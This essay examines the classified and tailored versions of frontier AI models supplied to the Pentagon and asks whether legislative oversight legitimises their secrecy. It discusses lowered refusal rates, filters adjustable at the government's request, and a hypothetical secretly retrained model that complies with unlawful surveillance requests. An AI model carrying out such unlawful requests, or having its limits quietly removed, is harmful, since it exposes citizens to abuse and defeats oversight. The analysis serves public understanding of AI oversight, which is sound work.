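# Classified government versions of frontier AI models, and whether legislative oversight makes their secrecy legitimate

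## Government versions of AI models and how state secrets are handled

Since 2025 the leading American AI developers have supplied the US government with altered versions of their models for national security work, and some of those versions run on networks that hold state secrets. The altered versions are based on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. A tailored model is a version of a frontier model whose training, instructions, filters or usage rules the developer changed for a government customer. A classified deployment is a model running on a government network approved for secret information, where only people with security clearances can use or inspect it.

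People outside government cannot see how these versions behave, what officials use them for, or most of the terms on which the companies sold them. The United States has kept other programs this secret, including spy satellites and covert operations abroad. The usual defense of this secrecy is that elected representatives know about the programs and oversee them on the public's behalf. Can an AI model secretly altered for the state be legitimate on the same grounds? Legitimacy here means a rightful claim to exercise power, which officials can lack even when they act within the law and most voters support them.

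A senator who has heard that the Pentagon runs its own version of ChatGPT knows about it only in the sense of knowing that it exists. It is much harder to know what the model will do when an officer asks for help with something unlawful, because of how these models acquire their behavior.

### How a model gets its behavior

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. In the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and a program adjusts the weights each time the prediction is off. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce several more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. It also has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

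Fine-tuning, which is further training on much less material, turns this into something people can use. The developer prepares example conversations in the style it wants. People or other models then score the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor the kinds of answer that scored well. Most refusals, in which a model declines to do what a user asks, come from this stage. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. If the training material pairs requests for nerve agent recipes with polite refusals, the model becomes likely to decline such requests, even when they are worded differently from the examples. The developer can control only roughly how far this spreads, so models sometimes refuse harmless requests and sometimes comply with dangerous ones.

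Developers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it. Standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, are ordinary text that the software places before every conversation, generally out of the user's sight. An operator can use them to state that the users are intelligence analysts or to rule out a subject, and can rewrite them in a minute. Filters are programs, separate from the model, that read requests or answers and block anything that matches a forbidden category. The filters, monitors and other controls that a developer runs around a model are called its safety stack.

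Military users quickly run into these controls. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines a request for help ranking targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). That is a sensible default for a product open to anyone with an email address. The software cannot check who is typing, so the developer decides what it should refuse based on a public that includes students, novelists and a few people planning murder. Few users are targeting officers acting on lawful orders, or analysts who urgently need a bomb-making manual translated.

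Governments usually tailor AI models so that they don't obstruct legitimate work, which is a reasonable aim. An analyst translating a document about explosives, for example, doesn't need a lecture on their dangers. But the same change may also remove an obstacle to illegal uses, so the government has to rely more on supervisors, audit logs, lawyers and congressional committees to prevent them.

How easily an inspector can check a government version depends on which part of the system the developer changed. Anyone with access can read the standing instructions, and an engineer can list the filters and identify which are off. Fine-tuning is harder to inspect because it changes billions of numbers by small amounts, and nobody can yet infer a policy from those numbers with confidence. To find out what the training did, an inspector has to examine the training material or send the finished model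 many requests and study its answers. Testing the public version is a poor substitute because the government version may answer differently, and the inspector is looking for those differences.

### Classification, clearances and special access

The United States classifies information at three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 defined them by whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage," "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The order also forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. However, the officials who classify information are also the first to apply that rule.

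A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to hold classified information up to a given level. To see any particular information at that level, the person must also have a "need-to-know", which means that whoever controls the information has judged that the person's official work requires it. For example, a colonel with a top secret clearance who manages submarine repairs is not entitled to read a top secret file on informants in Moscow.

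For most secrets, the need-to-know rule makes sense because it limits what any one leaker can reveal. With AI models, it can also keep out qualified evaluators. Relatively few people can competently evaluate a language model, and one who holds the right clearance may still be denied access because the program's managers see no need for a second opinion.

Special access programs are classified programs that restrict access beyond the ordinary rules for their level of secrecy. A department head sets one up after judging that the normal rules give too little protection to a particular weapon, operation or technique. Each program has its own list of people allowed access. The government acknowledges some of these programs and will not confirm that others exist. For a small group, known as waived programs, the Secretary of Defense can dispense with the usual reports to Congress and inform only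 a handful of senior members. The Pentagon has not announced that any frontier model is in a special access program, but this is weak evidence either way, since it does not announce unacknowledged programs.

The Defense Department uses a separate scale, called Impact Levels, to rate cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 5, or IL5, is the highest authorization for unclassified data. IL5 systems hold what the government calls controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records or procurement files, which it keeps from outsiders without classifying it. IL6 is for information classified up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) called IL7 a semi-official label, and people in the field generally use it for networks above secret.

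IL5 is the highest unclassified level, and IL6 is classified. Officials describe both unclassified and classified systems as "secure", and news reports about "the military's ChatGPT" often leave unclear which kind is involved.

### The deployments, from June 2025 to August 2026

The customer in most of what follows is the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 rebranding the department, and its press releases now use the new name. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, the defense reporter Vincent (2026) pointed out that officially changing the name takes an act of Congress.

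In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers and adjusted to, among other things, handle classified material better. Government users could already use two ordinary Claude models through Amazon's cloud. The new models could run in top secret environments, according to a person familiar with the product cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*.

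On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each award capped spending at $200 million. The CDAO (2025) said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps itself instead of answering one question at a time. The announcement contained few other details.

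More details became public only after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of contract paperwork, much of it heavily redacted. The contracts covered prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that those prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on the department's classified networks. If so, the summer announcement marked the important step toward classified use, though it hardly mentioned such use.

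GenAI.mil, which has had far more publicity, is unclassified. The Pentagon opened this web portal in December 2025 for its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and certified every tool on it for controlled unclassified information at IL5. The first tool was Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) also described as supporting unclassified work.

A model can be tailored for government use without being cleared for secret information. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez for the Pentagon's news service, calls the Gemini on GenAI.mil the department's "special version", yet it is not meant for secret information. A company can also install an unaltered commercial model on a secret network.

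Anthropic lost its position in classified government work in early 2026. The company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for vendors that the government considers a danger to its systems. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement permitting the use of its models across the military's classified networks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced the deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Trump gave the military six months to phase out Anthropic's Claude, which by then was widely embedded in military and national security platforms, according to Fortune (2026).

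In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the group of companies supplying AI for its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies whose products would go onto IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports give seven because Oracle joined later the same day. SpaceX is included because it owns xAI, which it bought earlier that year. Some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the list does not amount to eight new frontier models.

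At the time of the announcement, some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Federal News Network noted that it was also unclear how the department would use the tools, beyond broad references to warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations.

Grok and ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, also at IL5 and therefore unclassified. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's approval followed months of security testing. The Pentagon presented ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI separately supplies models on the department's classified networks, and readers can learn very little about those models from descriptions of ChatGPT Mil.

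### Where things stood in late 2026

In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than two million people had used the unclassified portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That would be about two thirds of everyone eligible. No comparable figure is public for the classified networks.

The government's version of a model is not necessarily the more powerful one, and the scale of the GenAI.mil portal does not mean its tools are sophisticated. In September, an official speaking anonymously complained of being unable to build agents on the portal or connect it to an inbox. The official claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, though that is one person's estimate.

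The Pentagon was meanwhile moving its classified AI work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that "about 90%" of the work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work already moved included everything on Maven Smart System, Palantir's data platform that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence. Michael also conceded that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026). The six months had run out at the end of August,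 so the military missed the deadline by some weeks.

The exclusion may not be permanent. The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws. A federal district judge threw out one designation in late August. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic filed a petition against the ruling on October 13. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would likely rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

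Within about eight months, the Pentagon replaced the model behind much of its classified AI work. The public followed the quarrel with Anthropic almost day by day, through lawsuits and posts on X. But it learned little about the replacements beyond the companies' names and Michael's remarks that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster.

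## What is changed when a model is tailored for government

Michael described how well the replacements worked but did not explain what OpenAI and xAI had changed to adapt their models for classified work. A "special version" can be anything from a retrained model to the ordinary product running on different computers. The table sorts the possible changes by layer.

| Layer | What a change does | Who can make it | Who could notice it |
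|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Shifts how the model tends to answer, including on requests nobody tried beforehand | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights and can retrain them | People who test the finished model at length or see the training material |
| Standing instructions | Set the role, subject and format for every conversation | The developer, the agency, or a contractor that builds software around the model | Anyone with permission to read them |
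| Safety stack | Blocks, passes or records particular requests and answers | Whoever runs the filters, usually the developer | The engineers who run it, and users when it blocks something |
| Usage policy | Changes what the customer promises, and leaves the model's answers as they were | The developer and the customer, by agreement | Anyone who can read the contract, though only people who see the actual use can spot a breach |
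| Place and staff | Determine whose computers run the model, who can update it and who is around to watch | The agency, the developer and the cloud company, by agreement | People with access to the site or network |

Several of these changes look the same to a user. If an analyst's request is refused, the cause may be the model's training, its standing instructions, or a filter that stopped the request before it reached the model.

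### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

Of the four companies that won the 2025 awards, Anthropic has described its tailoring in the most detail. Its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), reports that the models refuse less when they handle classified information, better understand intelligence and defense documents and cybersecurity data, and are more skilled in languages and dialects that matter to national security.

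Most of these changes improve ordinary competence, such as reading Pashto, and hardly anyone would object to them. The drop in refusals needs more explanation. Classification markings are everywhere on a secret network, so a model that refused to process marked documents, as a public model reasonably might, would be useless there.

Anthropic made at least some of these changes through training. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March over its designation as a supply-chain risk, mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks." It also describes the drop in refusals more broadly than the announcement did. According to the complaint, Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests that Anthropic prohibits for civilians, such as those involving classified documents, military operations and threat analysis.

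"Military operations" covers much more than reading classified documents. The model may have changed between June 2025 and March 2026, or only the description of it may have. Anthropic was also trying to convince a court that it had been a cooperative supplier, so it had reason to emphasize how much it had accommodated the military. Still, by its own account, Anthropic deliberately forbids civilian users some of the requests that the government model doesn't refuse, and it relaxed the rules for this customer.

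Anthropic changed its usage policy too. A government addendum lets officials use Claude to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the policy forbids civilians to do. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* quotes the company as keeping its restrictions on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. In the complaint, Anthropic gave a technical reason for one of its two disputed limits, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. It said it had neither trained nor tested Claude for that use, so the ban stands in for work not done on the model itself.

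A usage policy appears to do little without the other layers. Anthropic conceded in the complaint that its policy gives it no special ability to control or oversee what the government does. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Anthropic employees voiced alarm when they learned that the military had used Claude in the raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which suggests that the policy does little to keep staff informed of how the model is used.

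The announcement also includes an assurance that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models, but it doesn't include the results. They would help because someone has to decide whether a fluent summary of a secret document counts as a pass or a failure, and the sensible answer may be different for the government version than for the public one, even the opposite.

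### Who controls the filters

OpenAI emphasized its safety stack. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published the day after signing, says that OpenAI was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack. It also criticizes other labs, saying they had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies.

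OpenAI didn't name a lab in that sentence, but Anthropic was the obvious target because Claude had until then been the only model on the systems that handle the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The charge partly fits what Anthropic told the court nine days later about refusals and the weakness of its policy. But this doesn't establish that Anthropic had removed its guardrails, and OpenAI offered no evidence that it had.

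OpenAI's assurance about its own models is also narrower than it sounds, because a model can keep its safety training and all its filters and still refuse far less often than the public ChatGPT. OpenAI added that it would not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but did not say which safeguards those are.

The assurance depends heavily on where the model runs. OpenAI agreed to deploy only in the cloud, where it operates the filters and can update them. It excluded edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. Whoever holds such a device might remove the filters without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI says that in the cloud it can check independently whether the military respects its limits, partly by running classifiers, the programs that do the sorting in such filters.

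Where a model runs can be much of what makes it a government version. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in 2025, is a customized version of ChatGPT that can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Staff matter for a similar reason, because a cleared engineer may notice a change that no outsider could. A contract amendment dated February 27, 2026, which Biddle obtained, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Their task is to help officials set up and use the system, which is not the same as inspecting it. The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight," but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network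 contracts.

Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request," according to 9to5Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's "full discretion" and described Google's contract as reportedly more permissive. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called it "shameful," Fortune (2026) reported, and one of his complaints was the commitment to modify safety filters.

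Some of this may be routine, since Google already lets business customers loosen certain Gemini filters. But under the quoted wording, the government initiates the adjustments, with no stated limit on how far they may go. The wording also leaves unclear whether Google can refuse a request.

Less is public about xAI. In July 2025 xAI (2025) offered national security customers custom models, "custom versions for specific mission sets" and engineers with clearances, which suggests changes to training as well as staffing. Axios reported that by February 2026 xAI had accepted an "any lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems. No clause about Grok's filters is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI made the same promise as Google, or whether the Pentagon thought it needed to ask for one.

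An "any lawful use" clause belongs to the usage layer but may also restrict what a developer does in other layers. When the Pentagon asked for such terms on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal, OpenAI could not impose its own limits for moral or technical reasons, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes a stronger belief to both sides of the Anthropic dispute, that under such a clause a developer could not legally build a safety stack meant to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. If so, a company could own every filter and still have little freedom in setting them. OpenAI's agreement permits "all lawful purposes" while OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters, and the passages it published don't settle which prevails when a filter blocks a lawful request.

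### The "minimal refusal rates" document

One document released through the records lawsuit appears to describe the model the Pentagon wanted. It is a version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, that updates the 2025 prototype deal. The Intercept found that it required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "mission models" for national security work. The document defines these as OpenAI models built for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates."

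OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The dispute is over whether the text they agreed to is the one The Intercept received.

The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts and no drafts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. When it asked for confirmation, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon replied that The Intercept had the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the publication had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate.

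In OpenAI's denial, spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft the department had proposed. He said OpenAI had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, also suggested it might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He blamed the confusion on "stray voltage or wires crossing," promised a full account of how the mistake had happened, and then stopped answering.

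Days later the government's lawyer went further, saying that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but could give no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, then said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI." By early December 2026 no corrected document or further explanation had appeared in the press.

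OpenAI may well be right. Contracts go through many drafts, and a records office could easily pull the wrong file. A company would also be taking a risk by flatly denying the contents of a contract that a court might later order the government to release. But the government's lawyer initially confirmed the document, and neither party has produced the version they say they signed, which would settle the dispute.

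Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the language, so somebody in the department wanted a model that rarely refused and tried to write that into the contract.

The denials concern a specific phrase, and different wording could still produce a similar model. The February 27 amendment for classified networks has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. OpenAI therefore still seems to owe the military something called a mission model, but the public cannot read how the amendment defines it.

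Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model." The released wording is vaguer. It gives no refusal rate and no set of requests for measuring one, and a lawyer could read "minimal" as the lowest rate compatible with OpenAI's other rules. Khlaaf also objected to private companies setting the guardrails on a state's use of force, which she regards as the state's obligation. That objection would apply however often the model refused.

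### Which rules the specialized models follow

Breunig (2026), in *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment*, said much of the public debate has focused on usage terms, which he called a red herring. He argued that someone buying models for the armed forces should ask which "constitutions" or similar documents the developer has built into them.

Anthropic has published such a document for its public models. The constitution it released in January 2026 explains how Claude should behave and why, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic also has more detailed guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests. *Claude's new constitution* says these should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

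Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers only "mainline, general-access Claude models." The company says it has some specialized models that "don't fully fit this constitution," and that it will keep evaluating how to make its models meet the document's core objectives.

That passage doesn't name Claude Gov, but when the constitution came out, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company would not necessarily train military models on the same document. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic did not offer alternate constitutions for specialized customers "at this time," and that government users still had to obey the usage policy, which forbids undermining democratic processes. The constitution tells Claude not to help anyone seize power unconstitutionally, for example in a coup. Anthropic tries to train that refusal into its public models, but for military models the only assurance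 on record is a usage policy that people must choose to follow.

Claude Gov probably keeps most of the habits Anthropic trained into ordinary Claude, and "don't fully fit" could refer to a handful of exceptions about secret documents. The phrase is not enough to conclude that Claude Gov would help with a coup. But Anthropic has not published the exceptions, so Breunig's buyer would have to ask for them.

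Breunig goes too far in dismissing usage terms. A buyer who reads a constitution learns how the developer wanted the model to behave, but training doesn't reliably produce that behavior. A written limit on use at least gives an auditor something definite to compare with the logs.

### A stolen file and two versions of one model

Suppose an intelligence service steals a foreign army's 80-page design file for a rocket that carries nerve agent. The file is full of the army's own abbreviations. An analyst must write a two-page summary covering the rocket's range, how many exist and how soon the army could use them. She has the government version of a model on her classified network and the public version at home.

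The first difference between the government and public versions is where they are deployed. An inspector may not put a secret file into a public chatbot. But suppose she sets up the public version on an isolated machine and gives both versions the file.

The public version declines, citing the secrecy markings and the signs of theft, while the government version starts summarizing. Training probably explains the difference, since Anthropic lists fewer refusals with classified material among Claude Gov's improvements, but the standing instructions may contribute by stating that the model's users are cleared analysts. Training also explains why the government version gets the abbreviations right. If its summary uses the agency's usual headings, they most likely come from the standing instructions.

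In the public version, a filter blocks the ten pages on the chemistry of the agent, whatever the model would have done with them. On the classified network, the filter may be off, narrower, or still running. If it is still running, the analyst gets a summary that leaves out those pages. The usage policy determines only whether her request is within the rules, not what appears on her screen. Anthropic's terms could allow her to make a request that would be a breach if a civilian made it.

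The inspector can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. She deletes the government version's standing instructions and runs the file again. If the model still summarizes it, the instructions weren't necessary. She then bypasses the filters. If the government and public versions started from the same model, any difference that remains after both steps comes from training. She has to repeat each run many times because, as Anthropic noted in its complaint, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. These tests require an engineer's access to the system, which a visiting member of Congress would not get by sitting at the analyst's desk.

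She still can't tell whether the change was good just by finding the layer. Suppose she tries 100 requests, of which 95 are legitimate, like the summary. The other five are unlawful, such as a request to pick out Americans who wrote to the rocket's designer so that officials can read their mail without a warrant. The public version refuses 30 requests, 25 of them legitimate and five unlawful. One government version refuses only the five unlawful requests. Another also refuses five, but they are all legitimate, and it carries out every unlawful request.

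Both government versions refuse 5 percent of requests, down from 30 percent. The first keeps the public model's limits and makes fewer mistakes. The second has lost those limits and still makes some of the mistakes. To tell the two versions apart, the inspector needs the requests and a judgment on each one.

Those judgments can be difficult because reading an American's mail, for example, may be lawful if a court has approved it, and the model usually can't check whether one has. A developer might reasonably let the model comply with such a request and rely on supervision and logging to catch abuses.

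Asking for "minimal" refusals can also push a developer to make a model comply with unlawful requests. The first government version already accepts every legitimate request, so its developer could lower its refusal rate below 5 percent only by doing this.

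## What is kept secret, and from whom

The inspector in that example knew that a government version existed and had the access to test it. Voters, judges and members of Congress usually have much less access, and may not know that the version exists.

An agency can keep secret that a tailored model exists, how the developer altered it, what officials use it for, and what rules they must follow. People can know one of these things without the others. Anthropic announced that Claude Gov existed but said little about its training. OpenAI published parts of its contract but nothing about operations. Descriptions of disclosed uses can also be very vague. When it won its Pentagon award, Anthropic said that Claude was part of "mission workflows" on classified networks through Palantir. It said Claude helped agencies analyze large amounts of complex data, which could mean sorting maintenance records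 or choosing targets.

The public needs to know the rules the government follows, even when particular operations are secret. People can accept not knowing which house the police are watching, for example, but they need to know whether the police may watch houses without a warrant. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) proposes a statute to limit the government's use of unpublished law and argues that courts should presume against secret law unless Congress has clearly authorized it.

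The table covers the models that companies have announced and shows which of the four secrets each of six audiences knows. "Unknown" means that no public evidence settles whether that audience knows the secret.

| Audience | That the model exists | How the developer altered it | What officials use it for | What rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Known | A few general phrases | Broad categories, plus some operations that reporters uncovered | Clauses the companies chose to publish, and redacted contracts |
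| Congress as a whole | Known | Unknown beyond the public phrases | Unknown beyond press reports | Unknown beyond the public clauses |
| Intelligence committees | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Courts | Known | A short description in Anthropic's complaint | Unknown beyond court filings | The terms Anthropic fought over; unknown whether any judge has read the other contracts in full |
| The developer's uncleared executives | Known | Probably known for the company's own changes | Gaps, judging by what Anthropic's chief executive has said | Known for unclassified terms, unknown for any classified ones |
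| The model's users | Unknown whether they realize the model is a special version | Unknown | Their own tasks | Unknown which rules officials show them |

The defense of secrecy depends most on the intelligence committees, but almost nothing is publicly known about what they have been told. They do much of their work behind closed doors, so outsiders can't tell whether they have been briefed thoroughly or not at all.

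The developer's executives may not know how the government uses their model. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei did not know, Biddle reports. Even with a security clearance, he might have had no need-to-know. OpenAI says it will keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop" on its classified work. Those researchers could learn things they are not allowed to tell their uncleared bosses, who decide whether the company keeps selling the model.

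If the government held a model's weights, it could retrain the model without the company's executives, who could also lose track of how the model changes. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI center, as saying it would be "a big deal" if the companies had shared their weights. An Anthropic official told the outlet that the company does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions about the deals.

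The people who use a classified model may not know how it differs from the ordinary one, which is easy to overlook because they have access to it. An analyst who believes she is using the ordinary model may take its cooperation as a sign that her request is acceptable. If the developer has trained the model not to refuse such requests, its cooperation is no evidence that they are acceptable.

### Shallow and deep secrets

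Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, offers a way to compare government secrets without knowing what is in them. He starts from a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for disputes between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said, the secret is shallow. If she doesn't know the meeting happened, the secret is deep. She has a reason to ask questions, complain or look for another job only if she knows about the meeting.

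Many officials keep a government's secrets and many audiences might want to know them, so the same program can be a shallow secret to some people and a deep one to others. Pozen therefore replaces the two categories with a scale. A secret's depth depends on how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it.

Pozen's main example is an imagined CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. At first only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know. Then several Justice Department lawyers find out. Only a few more people know the secret, but it has become shallower because the lawyers have a different role. Their job is to enforce the law, which prohibits such killings, and they would probably object. A secret's depth also depends on when people learn of it. If the public learns of the plot immediately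 after the prime minister's death, Pozen would still call it a deep secret, because the public found out too late to influence the decision.

By his definition, a government secret is deep if a small group of similarly situated officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that nobody else can learn about, check or influence what the group does. It is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that they are being denied something relevant and have some idea what it is. A program that the executive reveals to the other branches but not to the public falls somewhere in between, which is where congressional oversight is supposed to put classified AI models.

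A shallow secret can still be bad, because people may know that a file exists without knowing that it records a crime. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon examines shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct, a problem she thinks the debate has neglected. Pozen agrees that a secret's depth does not determine whether it is justified, and accepts that some deep secrets may be harmless.

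### Claude Gov and a version nobody announced

Claude Gov is a shallow secret by most of Pozen's measures. Anyone who reads the news can know that it exists, including rival companies, judges and members of Congress who would never get access to it. They know roughly what Anthropic improved, though not which agencies use the models or what material went into their training. The secret is least shallow in its timing, because Anthropic said when it announced the models that agencies were "already" using them. Outsiders could and did argue about what happened next, but they had no chance to object before the first deployment.

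The secret would be deep on all four measures if an agency paid a developer to retrain the same model to sort Americans by their political activity, and put the work in an unacknowledged special access program. Forty people would know, all of them program staff or cleared engineers, and all their careers would depend on the program continuing. No committee or court would hear of it. The analysts who use the model would see its usual name and screen.

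Almost any secret looks shallow if one describes it broadly enough, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. A defender of the program might say, for example, that everyone knows the government tailors AI models, so this version is only one more undisclosed detail. Pozen has no formula for solving the problem, but he suggests asking whether the publicly known facts gave people real notice of the hidden ones. During the Second World War, Americans expected the government to keep its military tactics secret, but that expectation didn't give them notice of radiation experiments on human subjects.

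By this test, the Claude Gov announcement gives reasonable notice that there may be an unannounced version that is better at Pashto, but not that there may be one that sorts Americans by their politics. The announcement might even make such a version harder to discover, because a reporter who heard rumors of a special military Claude would naturally assume they were about the announced one.

AI models also weaken one of Pozen's reassurances. He doubted that secret laws could be very deep secrets, because officials have to reveal them at least to the people who enforce them. A secret order to open Americans' mail must reach the clerks who open it, and any clerk might refuse or call a newspaper. By retraining a model, a few engineers can change how it handles thousands of requests without the analysts who use it learning that there is a new rule. Some analysts may notice that the answers have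 changed, but far fewer people have to cooperate knowingly, so fewer might object.

### What the records lawsuit revealed

The Intercept sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that wants the public to know how the Pentagon uses AI and under what constraints. The 400-odd pages they obtained cover all four companies' 2025 agreements and later amendments.

The papers describe a much closer relationship than a software sale. Biddle found that all four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that works in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military operations and threats. The companies give feedback on the department's AI strategy, share forecasts of where their technology is heading, predict the risks of their own products, and join tabletop exercises, which simulate real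 situations. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

Under the contracts, this exchange should allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If the models keep changing, an accurate public description of one could be out of date within months. An overseer would need regular updates after the initial briefing.

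Later versions of the contracts added new items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It did the same to the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, leaving only the heading public. The section might let OpenAI check on the military, let the military check on OpenAI, or merely explain how technicians monitor the software for faults.

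Some of the redacted section may deserve to stay secret. A list of what the logs record, for example, would help a spy or a dishonest employee avoid leaving traces. But it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from learning that someone reviews the logs monthly, or which office that person works for. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. By redacting the whole section, the government is in effect claiming that it could not release any sentence in it.

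Still, the heading is useful because a member of Congress can now request the "System Oversight" section by name, which the public had no reason to ask about before the lawsuit. The same is true of the "mission models" in OpenAI's contract, regardless of the truth about the disputed draft that included a request for "minimal refusal rates." In Pozen's terms, the lawsuit turned several deep secrets into shallow ones. This happened late, more than a year after the companies signed the original agreements and about six months after OpenAI signed its amendment.

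### Why the spending databases miss these deals

The Pentagon's frontier AI awards are hard to find on USAspending.gov, the government's public record of its spending, because of the type of contract the Pentagon chose. Its notice for OpenAI's 2025 award calls it an other transaction agreement for a prototype. Such agreements lie outside the standard federal procurement rules, and the law that created the public record did not list them among the awards that agencies must report. DefenseScoop misidentified the four awards as indefinite-delivery contracts, which are a standard type.

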